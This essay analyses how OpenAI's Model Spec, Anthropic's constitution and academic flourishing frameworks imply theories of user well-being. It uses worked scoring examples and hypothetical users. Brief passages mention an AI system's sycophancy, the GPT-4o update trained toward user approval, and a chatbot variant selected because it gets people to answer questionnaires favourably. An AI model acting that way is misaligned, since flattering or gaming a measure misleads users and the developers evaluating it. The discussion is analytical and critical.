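A company that doesn't trust any single score can write a description of how its system should treat people and train the system to follow it. OpenAI does this with its Model Spec, and Anthropic does it with its constitution for Claude. A rule about when a model should obey a user, warn her or encourage her to see her friends implies something about what is good for her, even though OpenAI doesn't present the Spec as a theory of well-being.

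### What OpenAI tells its models about users

OpenAI published a new version of the Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Its five values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI calls faithfulness the foundation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes its explanation that this means "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them", which is compatible with a desire theory of well-being.

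What matters to a person may differ from what she asks for at the moment. In a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI rejects models that follow instructions literally or seek immediate approval, because they fail people in cases those people didn't foresee. It also rejects models that privately decide what someone "really" wants, because they replace her judgement with their own. OpenAI therefore tells its models to consider "how the user might respond to relevant information" or to a chance to think more carefully. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can raise the possibility that she will regret it, but it may not treat its prediction of what she would decide as a decision she has already made.

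This resembles the better-informed adviser that some desire theorists imagine, except that the real user makes the final decision. The model can give her the information and see what she does, so nobody has to work out what a perfectly informed version of her would want. But the model still chooses what to mention. People also regret generous emails, and a model that warned only about angry ones would be relying on a view about which feelings people should be wary of acting on.

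OpenAI applies the same approach to what a model remembers about a user. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of a model comparing job offers for a user. The model may use a priority she mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it shows her the assumption and lets her correct it. This protects her if she wanted predictable hours only while her children were small.

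### Rules that a user cannot switch off

OpenAI gives its rules different levels of authority. Its *Model Release Notes* say that nobody can override a root-level rule in any conversation. Its *Model Spec* (2025) says that user-level and guideline-level rules are defaults, which users or developers can override. A rule's level suggests what the rule assumes about the user's good. A rule she can cancel applies only as long as she doesn't object, while one she can't cancel protects something whatever she thinks of it, though what it protects may be other people's safety or the company's reputation.

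In October 2025, OpenAI added a root-level section called "Respect real-world ties". It discourages language that could contribute to a user's isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, even if the user sees the assistant as a companion. List theorists can easily justify this, because friendship is on their lists. A desire theorist can defend it on the grounds that most lonely people probably want friends, but that defense fails for a recluse who has tried company and prefers a chatbot. The section is much milder than the system that looked after Nora, because it limits what a model may encourage and doesn't send anyone to visit.

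Two months later OpenAI added stricter principles for users aged 13 to 17. When a teenager seems to be at risk, the model should encourage them to involve their parents or other trusted adults. Many subjectivists could accept this too, since they already make exceptions for people whose judgement is still developing.

Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a case from the new Spec in which a user who has called himself a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The model should give him both sides' arguments unless he has explicitly asked for a partisan account. This default puts giving him a balanced view ahead of his likely approval, since he might enjoy a one-sided answer more and rate it higher.

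| What OpenAI asks of a model | What the rule relies on |
|---|---|
| Help people pursue what matters to them | The user's own attitudes |
| Raise considerations she may have overlooked | The attitudes she would have with more information |
| Strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves | An objective good, autonomy, though most people also want it |
| Avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance | An objective good, ties to other people |
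| Give both sides of a political question unless the user asks otherwise | Both: balanced knowledge by default, and the user's explicit wish if he states one |

So the Spec as a whole resembles pluralism more than a hybrid theory, because some rules appeal to the user's attitudes and others to particular goods, without requiring both at once.

### Which of her instructions to follow

A user might ask the model to stop her from ordering sweets on impulse, then ask for a chocolate lava cake a week later. Under OpenAI's rule, the model should remind her of the earlier request and order the cake if she confirms she wants to make an exception. If she asks for cupcakes for her child's class, it should order them without asking, because that isn't the kind of order she was worried about.

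Her later instruction takes precedence because it has the same authority as the earlier one and is more recent. thezvi thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly, at least by making it considerably harder to change their minds. This hardly matters for cake. But the woman with the thalamic electrode begged for limits on her access to it and soon demanded it back, and if she had only needed to confirm her request, she would have had it within seconds. A day's delay would have served her better. The developer would then need a way to decide which requests to delay, and could not leave that entirely to her, since her two requests contradict each other.

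### Reasons, rules and what training adds

Anthropic describes its constitution as a detailed account of the values and behaviour it wants Claude to have. It uses the constitution in training and believes that explaining its intentions and reasons makes the model more likely to develop good values. thezvi contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's emphasis on principles and rules of action.

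Explaining the reasons for a rule should help a model handle cases that nobody listed in advance. Explanatory theories of well-being have the same advantage over bare lists. OpenAI seems to want this advantage too, since Infobae reports that the company reorganised the Spec partly to explain why a model should behave as it does.

Written rules are only part of a system's well-being specification, because the training signal also shapes what the system does. *SpecEval* (2025), which checks models against their developers' written rules, cites the GPT-4o update, in which OpenAI trained a sycophantic model even though the Spec already prohibited sycophancy. Anthropic warns that Claude's answers may not always live up to the constitution, and OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

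### Lists of flourishing

Academic researchers have written longer lists of what AI should promote, usually under the name "flourishing". In *Flourishing Considerations for AI*, VanderWeele and Teubner (2026) use the word to mean the degree to which everything in a person's life is good, including her community and surroundings. They work at Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, which measures flourishing with twelve questions, two for each of six domains. They also mention well-known alternatives by the psychologists Carol Ryff and Martin Seligman. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) propose another list in *Optimising for Flourishing*, and Teubner gives a slightly different one in *AI and Flourishing Initiative* for a project he runs with Ruan.

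| Framework | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| VanderWeele and Teubner | Happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships, financial security |
| Ryff | Purpose in life, personal growth, self-acceptance, positive relations with others, autonomy, environmental mastery |
| Seligman | Positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning, achievement |
| Ruan and colleagues | Physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being |
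| AI and Flourishing Initiative | Planetary, physical and mental, financial and material, relational, community and spiritual well-being |

All five lists include relationships, but otherwise they differ a good deal. Hooker's five goods include autonomy, achievement and knowledge. Only Ryff names autonomy, only Seligman names achievement, and none of the five lists names knowledge as a dimension of its own, though VanderWeele and Teubner discuss AI's effects on knowledge separately. A chatbot that did a student's homework might therefore lose points on one list but not on another.

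Some of the dimensions aren't parts of a person's good in the philosophers' sense. VanderWeele and Teubner say that financial security is a means to the other five domains. Planetary well-being matters to many people besides the user. Both belong in a sensible assessment of a technology, but an assistant that added them to a user's score could report that her life had improved when the only change was in her finances or the climate.

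VanderWeele and Teubner say that their list of six domains isn't exhaustive, and they defend the domains as "nearly universally valued across persons and cultures". That defense is a claim about what people value, so a subjectivist can accept the list as a good guess about most users. A list theorist can also accept it, as goods that most people are wise enough to value, and the two would disagree only about people like Nora.

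The paper's advice to developers is firmer than its definition. VanderWeele and Teubner say chatbots should more often send people back to friends, family, teachers or clergy, even when the chatbot could answer helpfully. They would also discontinue most or all chatbots designed for companionship, because they expect these to weaken people's capacity for real relationships in the long run. They cite a survey in which 52 per cent of American teenagers were regular users of AI companions. Their worry is reasonable, but there is still little evidence of long-term harm. Kirk and colleagues found no detectable difference in social health between users of warm and cold chatbots after a month, though the participants were adults who used the chatbots for only ten minutes a day.

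Ending a product takes the decision away from the people who like it. Elsewhere, VanderWeele and Teubner leave more to the user. They suggest that an AI product should ask users, after a certain time, whether they would be better off doing something else, and they want people to ask themselves regularly what sort of person they are becoming. Users answer these questions for themselves, though the questions come from the list.

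### How an indifferent person can get a high score

VanderWeele and Teubner call for benchmarks that measure whether AI promotes flourishing, and for randomised trials that use measures like their twelve questions. Whether such a measure would detect Nora's indifference depends on its wording and on how the developer combines the answers.

Suppose each question has a score from 0 to 10 and a developer adds up all twelve, for a maximum of 120. Nora scores 5 on each of the two questions about happiness and the two about meaning. The system has looked after everything else very well, so she scores 9 on each of the other eight, and her total is 20 + 72 = 92. A second woman loves her life but is often ill and short of money. On each question, she scores 10 for happiness and meaning, 9 for relationships, 7 for character, 5 for health and 4 for financial security. Her total is 90, so the developer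 concludes that Nora is doing slightly better.

The result depends heavily on what the two questions about relationships cover. Nora's 9s are accurate if the questions cover how often people visit and whether anyone would help in an emergency. If they cover her satisfaction with her friendships instead, she might answer 5 to both, and her total would fall to 84. Questions about satisfaction implicitly build some of the interest requirement into the measure. They also bring back the problem of adaptation, since a system could raise those scores by teaching her to expect less.

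A developer might instead grade a chatbot's answers, which is faster than following people's lives. Suppose Nora asks what to do with her free evenings. The chatbot suggests a walking group, a volunteer shift and a course on managing money, and a judge gives the answer 90 out of 100 in each of the six domains, for an average of 90. Nobody has asked whether any of these suggestions appeals to Nora, and the judge can't find out if the benchmark contains only questions and no information about the people asking them.

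The developer could add a seventh mark for her interest in the suggestions. If that mark is 10, the average falls only to about 79. A stricter method is the geometric mean, which multiplies the seven marks and takes the seventh root. A 0 for interest would bring the score to 0, but a 10 still leaves it at 65.8, just above a modest answer that scores 65 on all seven marks, so six high marks can still outweigh near-total indifference. The developer could prevent this by multiplying each of the other six marks by her interest in that suggestion, as in the product formula for the musician. The first answer then scores 9 in each domain and the modest one about 42.

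Ruan and colleagues recognise a related danger, that a good total can hide unacceptable losses in a single dimension of life or group of people, and they want protection against such losses. They also propose a measure called Return on Flourishing, which weighs the flourishing a system adds, beyond what would have happened without it, against the resources, risks and missed opportunities it involves. Suppose an app raises a person's score by 6 points for 100 hours of use, and a walking club raises it by 5 for 20 hours. The app adds more in total, but the club adds about four times as much per hour. That comparison is useful to someone who likes walking, but much less useful to someone who hates it.

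They say that Return on Flourishing is not a universal reward function. That restriction is wise, but a measure can guide optimisation even if nobody trains a system on it. If a company builds fifty versions of a chatbot and releases the one with the highest return, it has optimised for the score, and it may choose a version that is especially good at getting people to give positive answers on questionnaires. OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update went wrong in a similar way, because users' approval helped decide whether to release it.

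### Letting the user write the specification

The lists disagree, and each may miss what a particular person cares about, so some researchers want users to choose the goals themselves. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that developers have concentrated on preventing harm and should also build systems that support flourishing in a "user-authored" way. Contributors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

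They picture a system's possible behaviour as a landscape. Safety training steers the system away from pits such as manipulation and sycophancy, but leaves it anywhere in a wide region that is merely not unsafe. They want to add points that draw the system towards behaviour that is good for people. They hope this would prevent faults such as sycophancy before developers have to correct them one by one, much as positive psychology can reduce psychiatric symptoms. The analogy is only suggestive, because a system drawn to a mistaken idea of flourishing would pursue it just as steadily.

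To guard against that, they distinguish *consented guidance* from *technocratic imposition*. In consented guidance, a person authorises a system to help her align her immediate actions with her higher-order goals. In technocratic imposition, somebody else defines those goals or enforces them for her. One user might choose a system that simply follows instructions, and another one that holds her to long-term aims. Laukkonen and colleagues are concerned with who decides what the system should aim at, but they don't think letting the user decide means satisfying every preference regardless of what it is for.

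There is a good case for this arrangement, partly because it doesn't require developers to know which theory of well-being is true. A list of goods can still supply suggestions, so the grass counter would hear about chess and mathematics before he went back to counting. Nora could decline the astronomy lessons and the visitors. The musician could ask for help with her songs and say how many scales she is willing to practise for them. Each person's choices would also count against a company's mistaken view of what everyone needs.

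A person can still choose badly for herself. Hannah would have told the system to find her a house with a white picket fence, and she would have felt just as empty in it. A person who sets her own goal endorses it, but she may find nothing appealing in the result. A system that lets users set its goals would therefore have to keep checking with her after it had done what she asked.

Laukkonen and colleagues mention research that defines flourishing partly through brain states that support meaning, instead of through pleasure alone. Measuring those states could provide valuable evidence about how people are doing. But a developer who made them the target could recreate an old problem, because the easiest way to produce them might be an electrode that made the schoolteacher feel her life was full of meaning while she lay on the floor.

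They want communities as well as individuals to shape these systems, with many legitimate centres of oversight instead of one. This would stop a single company from deciding for everyone, but a woman's family or church may want something for her that she doesn't want. OpenAI has consulted the public on a larger scale, and its *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that more than 1,000 people worldwide largely agreed with the Spec, and that the company changed some rules where they disagreed. A survey is a sensible way to choose defaults, but a model can't use it to decide what to do for the recluse, who by definition wants something unusual.

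### When the parts of a specification conflict

Critics can object that a mixed specification only postpones the hard question. Suppose the schoolteacher tells her assistant to keep her company in the evenings, be honest with her and help her stay close to her friends. One Friday she is tired and wants to skip dinner with friends and talk to the assistant instead. Then she asks whether it missed her during the day. Her instructions don't settle whether the assistant should encourage her to go out, or how it can answer her question honestly without spoiling the evening.

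OpenAI's Spec gives part of an answer by ranking its rules. If a root-level rule about real-world ties conflicts with the user's wish for company, the root-level rule wins. This avoids having to decide how much comfort should count against friendship. But the ranking ignores how much is at stake, so a very slight risk of isolation would override a strong wish for one quiet evening. A model that applied the rule sensibly would let the user stay home this Friday and raise a concern if she missed the next five, but to do that it would have to weigh friendship against comfort.

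thezvi observes that the five values frequently conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have answers that several considerations support at once. The angry email is an easy case in this respect, since faithfulness, agency and care all favour asking her to think again. A harder case is a student who wants a finished essay and knows that he will learn nothing from it. Faithfulness favours writing it, while agency favours helping him write it himself. OpenAI's new guidance on agency consists of defaults, so if no other rule applies his explicit instruction should prevail. VanderWeele and Teubner think that chatbots made specifically to solve homework are likely to impede learning, and would want a developer to consider that before building one. The same student would get an essay under one framework and a tutor under the other.

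Postponing a decision is sometimes reasonable. If the assistant asks the schoolteacher on Friday what she would like to do, it can learn that she has a headache or has quarrelled with the host, which nobody could have put in a specification months earlier. Asking works well when she can see the conflict and has time to think, and when the system asking her has not shaped her wishes.

Users wouldn't tolerate an assistant that asked permission for each of the many small choices it makes in every conversation, such as how warm to sound and whether to end with a question that invites the user to stay. If the specification doesn't settle these choices, training will, and training for engagement may increase attachment too, as happened with the warm chatbots.

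Developers could handle some of these conflicts by setting minimums, in line with Ruan and colleagues' concern about losses in a single dimension. The assistant would follow the user's own priorities as long as no important part of her life fell below its minimum. This is simpler than weighing up every evening, because above the minimums the assistant would not have to work out how much of one good makes up for less of another. But somebody has to choose the minimums, and they will most affect the people who want least of the good being protected. For example, a minimum of seeing one friend a month would constrain the recluse but not the schoolteacher.
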